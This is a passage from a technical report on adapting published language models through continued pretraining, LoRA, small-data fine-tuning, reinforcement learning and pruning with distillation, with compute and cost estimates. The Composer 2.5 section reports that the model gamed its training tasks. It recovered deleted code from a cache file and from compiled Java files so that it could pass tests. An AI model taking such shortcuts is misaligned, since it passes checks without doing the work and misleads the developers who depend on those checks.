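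The team first replaced Qwen3's vocabulary, the set of tokens into which it divides text. The original has about 151,000 tokens, chosen to cover many languages and programming code. The new one has 49,000 chosen for Portuguese, which shrank the part of the model that stores vocabulary by about 68%. Each new token needs a starting set of numbers, which the team calculated from Qwen3's existing tokens without any training.

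The largest model, with 3.7 billion weights, scored 59.21 on the team's combined Portuguese measure, compared with 57.86 for the Qwen3 base model of about the same size. It also beat the older Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, which scored 57.97. The gain is modest, and most of the model's Portuguese ability evidently came from Alibaba's original training. The team estimated that the extra training used less than 0.13% of the compute used for pretraining. Training a model of this size on 50 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 800 hours on one H100 at 39% of its peak speed.

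*Gaperon* (2025) reached that 39% efficiency in training a family of French and English models from scratch. The model with 8 billion weights took 164,000 H100-hours for 4 trillion tokens, and the one with 24 billion took 211,000 for 2 trillion. In return, training from scratch gave the developers control over all the training data, which adapting a published model cannot provide.

Continued training can take even less compute when little text exists. *Sunflower* (2025), a project on Ugandan languages, did continued pretraining on a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights for about eight hours on eight H200s. Even at the chips' peak speed, those 64 chip-hours could have covered only about 1.2 billion tokens. The team trained the model once on each book, recording transcript and translated document, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

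Translation across many languages takes more compute. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, used up to 50,000 training steps on 256 A100s. Where the vocabulary changed, it first trained only the layers that read and write tokens, for 10,000 steps on 80 A100s, so that the unfamiliar tokens could not disrupt the rest of the model.

The Portuguese team trained on Portuguese alone, without the replay that Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. That may be reasonable for a developer who doesn't mind if the model gets worse at Chinese. How much forgetting matters depends on which old abilities the developer still needs.

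### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, developers usually count only the model's errors in predicting the example answer, so the model learns to respond to requests without also learning to write them. SFT can work with few examples because the model already has most of the necessary knowledge. For instance, a base model has been trained on many summaries and needs only some examples of producing one when asked. SFT is a poor way to teach a model a body of facts that was missing from its earlier training data.

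Full fine-tuning still needs room for corrections and running averages for every weight. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a way round this called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to some of the tables in which the model stores them:

new table = W + B × A

If W, the original table, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, but B and A together contain only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The narrow dimension, 16 in this example, limits how complicated the change to W can be. Hu and colleagues reasoned that adapting a model to a task usually needs only a simple change. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2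 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. Every token still passes through the whole model, and the error signal still travels back through it. The developer only skips calculating corrections for the original weights, which is about a third of the usual 6 FLOP per weight.

*COMPASS* (2026) shows how little training time and storage a small addition to a model can now need. Its developers trained a separate addition, called an adapter, for each language they wanted a model to handle. An adapter for Llama 3.1 8B took 105 minutes to train and occupied 40 megabytes, while a full copy of the model takes about 16 gigabytes. About half the training time went on examples borrowed from other languages. Switching between loaded adapters took less than a millisecond, so one copy of the model could serve speakers of many languages.

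The restriction that lets LoRA protect a model's old abilities also limits how well the model learns new ones, especially when there is a lot to learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues, found both effects when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. A company that wants its own tone and format will probably lose nothing by using LoRA, but one with tens of billions of tokens in a new language should usually train all the weights.

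### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Two projects from early 2025 appeared to show that a university group could build a strong reasoning model for tens of dollars. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made the first, s1, from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a published model with 32 billion weights. They collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and chose 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Google's Gemini generated a written chain of reasoning for each. SFT on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $21. Press reports put the cost at under $50.

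On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, s1 solved 50% of the problems, up from 27% for the starting model. It reached 57% when the researchers stopped it from finishing early by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so the increase from 50% to 57% is two problems.

Choosing good examples mattered more than having many. A model trained on a random thousand examples from the same pool scored 37%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53%, slightly better than the chosen thousand, but took 394 H100-hours.

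Yixin Ye and colleagues went a little further with LIMO, short for "less is more". They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 examples and at first reported 57% on the same competition and 95% on MATH, a larger set of competition problems. An earlier approach that used about 100,000 examples had reached 6.5% and 59%. Ye and colleagues argued that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining and needed only a few excellent solutions to learn how to apply it.

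The headline costs leave out almost everything that made these results possible. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for this model. Fine-tuning s1 used less than one part in 100,000 of that, even assuming the chips ran at peak speed. Both projects also relied on training data from stronger models. Gemini generated the reasoning for s1, and DeepSeek's R1 and models derived from it generated many of the solutions for LIMO.

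LIMO's results depended heavily on the starting model. When Ye and colleagues trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples, it solved only about 10% of the AIME problems. The difference must come from what Alibaba changed between the two models, including adding far more training data.

Small datasets don't give the best results either. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on about 800,000 examples that R1 helped produce, and reported 73% on the same competition. Still, $21 is a fair figure for what Muennighoff and colleagues did themselves, and another group could repeat it for about as much. That buys a large improvement in one skill for someone with access to a suitable starting model and a teacher, but it doesn't include the cost of making either model.

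### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Too much pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune, and Springer, Goyal and colleagues measured this effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They used OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights whose developers published copies from many points in its training. They fine-tuned several of these copies on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for teaching helpful and harmless answers, and chose the best learning rate for each.

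Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pretraining gave no overall benefit after fine-tuning.

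The researchers attribute this to long pretraining making the weights more sensitive to any change. They tested the explanation on much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, by adding random noise. The longer a model had trained, the more it was damaged by the same amount of noise or by fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

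OLMo-7B showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 2,500 when OLMo-1B's decline began, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show one. If that ratio determined when the decline begins, many small models in use today would be well past that point. Alibaba reports training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 9,000 per weight for the 4-billion-weight version. The Portuguese team still improved that version, though they had no copy with less pretraining to compare it with.

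Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the problem to lowering the learning rate near the end of pretraining rather than to the number of tokens alone. They measured how much a model's predictions changed when they added noise to its weights. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, both trained at a steady learning rate for most of the run, this sensitivity stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in SmolLM3.

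The explanation fits the OLMo-1B results, because each published copy came from a different point in a falling schedule. It fits the small models less easily, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run and longer training still made the models more fragile. The longer runs did spend more steps at low rates, which may account for some of the effect. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational and comes mainly from models with 1 to 3 billion weights.

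They also found that fine-tuning with a low learning rate causes less forgetting, even when the model fits the training examples equally well. They advise using the lowest rate that still gives good results on the new task. But they measured success on the training examples, not on unseen ones, so they can't say how much performance a developer might lose by following this advice.

Publishers could help by also releasing the weights from before the learning rate is lowered at the end of training. Gaperon's developers kept the rate constant for most of the run partly so that others could continue training from any point. When only the final weights are available, a developer can fine-tune two or three candidate models on a small part of the data, try several learning rates for each, and compare the results on the new task and the old ones.

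## Adding reinforcement learning to a published model

Supervised fine-tuning needs example answers written by a person or a stronger model. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only tasks and a way to score attempts at them, so a developer can use it where good examples are scarce. But the model has to generate its own training material, which takes a lot of compute. The companies described below have used anywhere from perhaps a hundredth of the starting model's compute to several times as much.

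### The training loop and its compute

A round of RL has four steps:

1. The developer's software picks a batch of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. The model attempts each task several times. Its attempts differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
3. A program or another model scores every attempt.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely, and the next round starts from the new weights.

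Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, described this loop in unusual detail when it released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. The starting model was the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion weights, 12 billion of them active. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, in *INTELLECT-3*, report that each round covered 256 problems, with 16 attempts at each. To decide which attempts to encourage, they compared each one with the others at the same problem:

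advantage = score of the attempt − average score of its group

If 4 of the 16 attempts solve a problem and each solution scores 1, the average score is 0.25. The correct attempts then get an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25. The algorithm makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The team's software therefore discarded such groups and stopped drawing problems that the model always solved. RL works best on tasks that the starting model can already do some of the time.

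Scoring the model's answers also takes work. The team's program for checking mathematical answers rejected some correct ones, so a second model rechecked every answer the program had marked wrong. For programming problems, the software ran each solution on up to 15 tests, with more than 4,000 isolated test environments running at once.

Senghaas and colleagues assigned 44 of their 60 servers to generating attempts and only 16 to training, even though generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight and learning from it takes 6. Generation needed more servers because a model must produce each token before it can start on the next, and its chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. During training, the model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel.

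Attempts also vary greatly in length, and waiting for the longest would leave most chips idle. Prime Intellect's software started a new attempt whenever a group finished and switched to the latest weights even in the middle of an attempt. A round took about 1,500 seconds this way and more than twice as long without those mid-attempt updates.

The published curves cover about 600 rounds, or a little over ten days. Even if every attempt had used its full allowance of 65,536 tokens, generating and learning from them all would have taken about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion FLOP a second in the usual 16-bit format, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, and the H200s that Prime Intellect used have the same peak speed. By this count, the 480 chips averaged less than 4% of their peak, while pretraining typically reaches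 15% to 35%. Their true average may be higher, because the rule leaves out discarded attempts and the extra arithmetic for long texts.

### What INTELLECT-3 cost

Prime Intellect did supervised fine-tuning, RL and the experiments that led up to them on 512 H200s over two months, which comes to about 740,000 chip-hours. It doesn't give a dollar cost, but at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charges for an H100, an older chip, the rental would come to about $1.5 million. The RL run used only about 120,000 of those chip-hours, a sixth of the total.

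INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base model on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues ran. It scored 88.0% against 82.0% on the 2025 AIME and 69.3% against 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it led only narrowly, 74.4% to 73.3%.

Only part of the model's improvement over Z.ai's version came from RL. Supervised fine-tuning had already taken it past that version on AIME 2025, and RL then raised its score from roughly 85% to 88%. Much of the fine-tuning data contained reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1. Scores were still rising when the RL run ended, and Senghaas and colleagues expected more training to help.

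### Harvey's Tenet

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, announced Tenet as its first model trained from published weights. Harvey started from Kimi K3 and worked with Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for others. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes about 1,750 training tasks, each built around a client matter. The model receives a short request, written as if by a partner at the firm, and a folder that mixes important and irrelevant files. It searches the folder, reads documents and drafts the requested memo or contract.

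Tasks have an average of 50 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the draft cites the right document. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, judged the results. The reward combined the share of criteria met with the number of underlying legal issues solved, plus a bonus for meeting every criterion. Partial credit lets the training algorithm learn even when no attempt is perfect. A small adjustment to the reward favoured shorter documents. Harvey says it used synthetic, public and expert-written data, and no customer data.

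Harvey trained K3 with LoRA, but the addition was large because it had a narrow dimension of 64 and covered every expert in the network. Based on the dimensions Moonshot AI gives for K3, the part that modifies the experts has about 105 billion numbers, which is still less than 4% of K3's weights.

Fireworks AI reports these scores:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet | Who wrote the test |
|---|---|---|---|
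| Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) | 10.8% | 19.7% | Harvey |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% | Harvey |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% | Mercor |
| Redline Bench | 49.3% | 55.5% | Crosby |

The two LAB scores count only tasks on which the model met every criterion, which makes small improvements look large. If a task has 50 criteria and each is an independent chance to fail, a model that meets 95.7% of them passes about 11% of tasks, while one that meets 96.8% passes almost 20%. Real criteria aren't independent, but Tenet's score could be nearly double K3's even if it meets only slightly more of the criteria. The improvement may still be worth paying for, since a lawyer has to find and fix each mistake. A task costs $5.62 to run with K3 and $5.92 with Tenet, so the cost per fully correct result falls from about $52 to $30.

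Training raised the model's score on APEX Agents by 6.5 points, from 67.5% for K3 to 74.0% for Tenet. Harvey ran both models in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes results back to it. The gain appears to be 15.2 points if Tenet is compared with K3's published score of 58.8%, but that score comes from Mercor and not from Harvey's harness.

The main LAB comparison also mixes two set-ups. The evaluation company Vals ran K3, and Harvey ran Tenet in the standard public harness with one extra tool. On LAB Contracts, where Harvey ran both models, the 2-point gain equals one task out of 50. Redline Bench may be the fairest test of whether the training carries over to other legal work, because Harvey used Crosby's standard harness and says Tenet had not seen the benchmark in training.

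All of Tenet's scores come from companies involved in making it. Mercor also ran a test of legal knowledge without showing Harvey the questions, but it had helped to build Harvey's training data. Even so, the results are consistent with a real but modest gain on long legal tasks and no obvious loss of legal knowledge.

Harvey also trained separate models for narrower jobs. With Applied Compute, it used RL to teach GLM-5.2 to fill in tables from large sets of documents. Harvey reports better citations than the strongest alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost per cell.

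### Tenet's compute as a share of K3's

Harvey used about 150 Nvidia B300s for two months, or about 216,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $1.1 million. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires several more assumptions, and Moonshot's compute for K3 is also uncertain. The table shows Harvey's compute as a share of Moonshot's under the assumptions that give the lowest and highest results.

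| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 150 chips for 60 days | 150 chips for 60 days |
| Peak speed of a B300, in FLOP per second | 2.25 × 10^15 | 2.25 × 10^15 |
| Average share of peak reached | 2% | 30% |
| Tenet's compute, in FLOP | 3.5 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^23 |
| K3's pretraining data, in tokens | 36 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| K3's pretraining compute, in FLOP | 2.2 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
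| Tenet's share of K3 | 0.2% | 5% |

The peak speed is for 16-bit arithmetic and is about 2.3 times an H100's. The low utilisation figure is near what the usual rule gives for INTELLECT-3's RL run, and the high one is typical of efficient pretraining. The range for K3's training data runs from the amount Moonshot used for K2 to the amount Alibaba reports for Qwen3.

An estimate based on the number of attempts is much smaller. Harvey describes more than 10,000 attempts in each pass through its training data, and Fireworks AI mentions tens of thousands for each saved version of the model, with more than 100,000 generated tokens in each attempt. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active weight, and learning from it with LoRA takes about 4. If the final run used 50,000 attempts of 200,000 tokens each, the total would be 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or less than 0.1% of K3's pretraining.

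Low utilisation can't easily explain such a wide gap. The two months probably included experiments, abandoned runs or more attempts than the round numbers used here, and the token count leaves out the judge and most of the documents the model read. The whole Tenet project probably used about 1% of K3's pretraining compute, and almost certainly less than 10%. Adding K3's own RL to its pretraining compute would lower the share further. According to codepointer, Moonshot ran that RL in 51 million isolated environments.

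### Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI models write and edit code. It released two models, Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May, both built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a successor to K2 with the same number of weights. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team compared candidate base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information. It also considered how efficiently each would run.

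Cursor began with continued pretraining, mostly on code. The team used most of the compute on passages of 32,000 tokens, then trained for a shorter time on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, and finished with a little supervised fine-tuning. To find out whether continued pretraining would help the later RL, the team tested it on a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They gave the model three amounts of continued pretraining, then applied the same supervised fine-tuning and RL to each version. Versions that predicted code better before RL earned more reward after the same number of RL steps.

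That is useful evidence that continued pretraining and RL can complement each other, but it comes from three versions of one model. It also doesn't show that continued pretraining was a better use of compute than more RL would have been.

Cursor trained Composer 2 with RL in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the real product, to match the conditions in which customers would use the model. It updated all of the model's weights rather than using LoRA. The reward depended mainly on the quality of the solution, with smaller adjustments for things like coding style and wasted effort. The team had to add some of these adjustments during training, for instance after the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments.

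CursorBench, the company's main test, uses tasks from its engineers' work. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two public benchmarks of software repairs. The table combines scores from the technical report and Cursor's product page. Moonshot's own results for K2.5, where it published them, are in brackets.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
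|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench v3.1, with harder tasks | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 (73.0) | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 (50.8) | 61.7 | 69.3 |

Composer 2's largest gain by far is on Cursor's own test, CursorBench-3, which most resembles the model's training. It scored between Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and GPT-5.4 (63.9) on that test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored less than a point above Moonshot's reported score for K2.5. The gain on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, is at least 10 points on either comparison.

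Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the model learns to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For some of these tasks, a model removed a feature from a working program, and Composer 2.5 had to rebuild the feature so that the program passed its original tests. Composer 2.5 sometimes found shortcuts. It recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file in one case and reconstructed missing code from compiled Java files in another. Cursor used monitoring programs to catch this, which added to the work of training.

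Cursor did not name Kimi K2.5, the starting model for Composer 2, in its launch announcement. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor only after others had reported the connection, in a statement of 20 March that Willison (2026) reproduced. Moonshot said Cursor had access to K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor named the starting model in its later technical report and in its announcement of Composer 2.5. Without the disclosure, an outsider could easily have credited Cursor with training a near-frontier model from scratch.

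Cursor says it contributed about 75% of the total compute for Composer 2 and 85% for Composer 2.5. It therefore used about three times the starting model's compute for Composer 2 and almost six times for Composer 2.5. Both are far above one-third of the starting model's compute, the level at which European guidance begins to treat a modifier as a model's provider.

K2.5's training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP if Moonshot added roughly 15 trillion tokens to K2's 15.5 trillion. On that basis, Cursor used about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of its own for Composer 2 and 3.3 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. These estimates rely on percentages that Cursor reported itself. It didn't separate continued pretraining from RL or say whether the total includes compute for generating attempts and running failed experiments. If Cursor measured chip-hours or money instead of FLOP, the estimates could be far from the true figures.

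### Whether RL adds ability

RL clearly makes models more likely to succeed on a given attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets models solve problems the starting model could not. If it doesn't, a developer should put most effort into choosing the strongest starting model, because RL will not add abilities that model lacks.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) made the case for doubt in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt was correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

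1 − (1 − p)^k

The models trained with RL did better when given one attempt at each problem. But with tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and often solved more problems. This held in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images.

To see how this can happen, suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. RL raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero, so the average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, however, the starting model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes models favour solutions they could already find, and narrows the range of what they try.

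In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Random rewards raised its score on a standard set of mathematics problems by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. The model could not have learned mathematics from random rewards. Shao and colleagues think the training algorithm amplified a habit the model already had, such as working through problems by writing code. The same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, so the result may not generalize beyond Qwen.

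Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen many questions from the same test set in pretraining, since it could reproduce the rest of a question more than half the time when given the first 60%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards reliably improved the model. This weakens the case that rewards don't matter, but it also casts doubt on many other RL gains measured with Qwen models on those test questions.

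Other replies question how Yue and colleagues counted success. Many mathematics problems have a short numerical answer, which a model can reach by faulty reasoning if it gets enough attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a solution only if another model also judged its reasoning correct, and found that RL models kept their lead even with many attempts. That result depends on how well the judging model can detect bad reasoning. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer than most earlier studies had, on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model was weakest.

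Cursor reports that in a much larger model, Composer 2, both the average score and the best score over several attempts rose during RL. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this to suggest that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. That may be right, but both scores could also rise without any new ability. If RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt from 2% to 20%, its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 15% to 83%, even though it could already solve the problem before RL. A stronger test would be to give K2.5, after its continued pretraining but before RL, hundreds of attempts at each problem that Composer 2 solves.

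These studies suggest that short RL runs mainly make existing abilities more reliable, and that long runs on varied tasks can sometimes add new ones. The way RL works gives some reason to expect this. A model that never succeeds at a task gets no signal from a pass-or-fail reward, but it can learn parts of the task from partial credit or easier problems and later combine them.

Whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or makes an existing one more reliable matters less to most buyers than to researchers. A lawyer can't use a model that produces one good memo in 200 attempts, so training it to succeed half the time adds value even if the model already had the ability.

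### What sets the size of the bill

Most of the arithmetic in an RL run depends on the number of attempts, their length and the number of active weights. Training a model for a narrow job takes fewer attempts because the developer needs fewer kinds of task and can stop once the model is good enough for its customers. Harvey used 64 attempts per update. INTELLECT-3, which had to improve at mathematics, science, programming and research at once, used 4,096 per update, although its attempts were probably shorter and the model was much smaller.

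A larger starting model needs more compute per token but may learn faster. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) trained all of K3's weights on a difficult programming task. Within a day, after 50 steps, K3 matched the performance that a model with about 300 billion weights had taken several days to reach. This is a single comparison from a company that sells such training, and Feng and Bertoncini don't report how many chips each model used. Retraining every weight also creates practical difficulties that LoRA mostly avoids. A full saved copy of K3 in training takes up about 28 terabytes, and an ordinary shared storage system needs well over an hour to write it.

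Developers also pay for preparation, people and failures. Harvey needed legal experts to write and check its data. Rewards collapsed in Prime Intellect's early tests with the training algorithm that Harvey later used, and Harvey added several safeguards against this. Small differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it can also ruin a training run after several days. Harvey and Cursor both used Fireworks AI's systems, so a small developer can rent some of this expertise.

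Competing with the best models takes far more compute because the easy gains run out. Cursor used nearly twice as much of its own compute to train Composer 2.5 as it did for Composer 2, if the company's percentages are comparable. Composer 2.5 scored about 6 points higher than Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual and about 8 points higher on Terminal-Bench. Cursor has since begun training a larger model from scratch.

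At 20% of peak speed, the extra training for Composer 2 would have taken about 11 million hours on B300 chips, or $55 million at the same assumed $5 an hour, about 50 times the estimate for Tenet. A company with a well-defined job and a good way to score it can afford something like Tenet, but very few can afford to repeat what Cursor did, even though anyone can download the same starting model.

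## Making a published model smaller, larger or differently built

Further training changes a model's weights, but not how many there are or how they are arranged. Composer 2.5 is as large as the Kimi K2.5 that Cursor started from, and no amount of RL would make it small enough to run on a laptop. A developer who needs another size or design can alter the trained network and then train it again to repair the damage, instead of starting from scratch. The repair takes the least training when the altered network already behaves much like the original.

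### Pruning, then learning from the original

Pruning removes parts of a network. Depth pruning takes out whole layers, while width pruning keeps every layer but makes it narrower. NVIDIA's Minitron project set the pattern for later work. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, describe four main steps:

1. Run 1,024 samples of text through the original model and record how strongly each part responds. A weak response marks a part as unimportant.
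2. Remove the least important parts, in several combinations that reach the intended size.
3. Train each candidate on about 1.8 billion tokens and keep the best. The order of the candidates changes a good deal during this stage, so a choice made straight after pruning would be unreliable.
4. Train the chosen candidate by distillation, with the original model as its teacher.

Distillation works better here than through a paid interface, where the imitator usually sees only text. A developer who has the teacher's weights can read off the probability it gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%, the student learns both numbers. Training reduces this quantity, summed over the vocabulary, which is zero when the two models agree:

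loss = Σ p(teacher) × log [p(teacher) / p(student)]

NVIDIA pruned its Nemotron-4 15B model to about 8 billion and 4 billion weights and trained each smaller model on 94 billion tokens. It had trained an older 8-billion-weight model from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many. The pruned 8B model scored 63.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 54.7 for the older model and 66.6 for the 15B original. The two 8B models come from different generations, so better training data may explain part of the gain.

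A comparison at equal compute is more convincing. A 4B model trained from scratch scored 24.4 on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers. A model pruned to 4B and then trained in the ordinary way also scored at chance, but one trained by distillation after pruning reached 37.8. Pruning in two stages, first to 8B and then to 4B, raised the distilled model's score to 42.5.

The compute saved depends on who trained the original model. NVIDIA had to train the 15B model too, so compute for the whole family of three fell only 1.8-fold. A developer who downloads the 15B model saves far more, though less than 40-fold, because the teacher also has to process every token. At 2 FLOP per teacher weight, this raises the compute per token for the 8B student to about 1.6 times what it would otherwise be, so the saving is about 25-fold.

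### Pruning another company's model

People who download a model usually lack its original training data. This is a problem for distillation because a teacher model gives poorer guidance on text unlike the data it was trained on, as Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*. They therefore first trained their teacher, Mistral NeMo, on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's data. They then pruned Mistral NeMo from 12 billion weights to 8 billion and distilled the smaller model on 380 billion tokens. The smaller model scored 69.5 on MMLU, slightly above Mistral NeMo's 69.0 and well above the 65.3 of Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B.

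NVIDIA compares the 380 billion tokens it used with the 15 trillion used to train the Llama model, a 40-fold difference. Including the teacher's extra training and predictions, NVIDIA's compute was about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, a difference of about 20-fold. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish model that developers outside NVIDIA made with the same method.

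### What a pruned model forgets

Removing layers does more harm than narrowing them, though the difference is small on some tests. Sreenivas and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B to about 4.5 billion weights both ways and trained each version on 94 billion tokens. The version with half the layers ran 2.7 times as fast as the original, and the narrower one ran 1.8 times as fast. Their MMLU scores were close, at 58.7 and 60.5. But on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school arithmetic problems, the version with half the layers solved only 16.8%, compared with 41.2% for the narrower one and 48.6% for the original.

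*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned the depth-pruned model further and still measured only 23.9% on GSM8K. On a test of short Python programs, the model kept about a third of the original's score. NVIDIA got better results with more elaborate post-training, which included mathematics and code. Its tuned version scored 71.1% on GSM8K, against 83.8% for Meta's own tuned model. The damage is therefore not always permanent, but distillation on general text didn't repair it.

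The French company Mistral went further down in size. As *Ministral 3* (2026) explains, it pruned a 24-billion-weight model to 14 billion, trained that by distillation, pruned the result to 8 billion, and then repeated the process to reach 3 billion. The models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Mistral reports these scores before post-training:

| Test | Original, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
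|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

Factual recall falls steadily, as expected when fewer weights have to store the same facts. Mathematics improves even in the smallest model, presumably because of the new training data. The image results fall fastest, although all the models use the same image encoder. A developer who looked only at MMLU would underestimate the losses in factual recall and image performance. Mistral also found that a teacher more capable than the 24B original produced no better students at this stage.

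### Pruning for a particular machine

Recent methods prune in smaller steps, or choose the new shape to suit the hardware. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA reduced a model from 120.7 billion weights to 75.3 billion in three rounds. After each round, the team trained the model on 24 to 53 billion tokens and then measured again which parts mattered, because removing one part can make another more important. They then ran a longer distillation. Performance on software engineering had dropped the most, so they finished with RL on software tasks. The smaller model serves about twice as many requests on the same eight chips.

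*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that NVIDIA shrank a later model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion, using 120 billion tokens of training that took 128 chips about 64 hours. At the $5 per chip-hour assumed above for Harvey, that is about $41,000. The model's average score on nine tests fell from 57.6 to 54.7. Because NVIDIA had distilled only on text, it had to repair the model's vision separately by training it further on images. It then stored most of the weights in about 2 bits each, which shrank the file from 148 gigabytes to 22. NVIDIA says a larger model stored this coarsely performs better than a smaller one stored more precisely in the same amount of memory.

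The number of weights is in any case a poor target. *AutoCompress* (Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs that each had 3.61 billion weights, 1.26 billion of them active. The deeper, narrower one took 35% longer to respond on a gaming card. The paper's software instead times individual layers on the machine that will run the model and searches for a design that meets limits on speed and memory. For a video-game character that had to fit in 4 gigabytes and answer within 750 milliseconds, it scored 6.57 points higher on average than a version of Minitron adapted to the same limits. In a data centre, where the only limit was on speed, the gain was 0.57 points.

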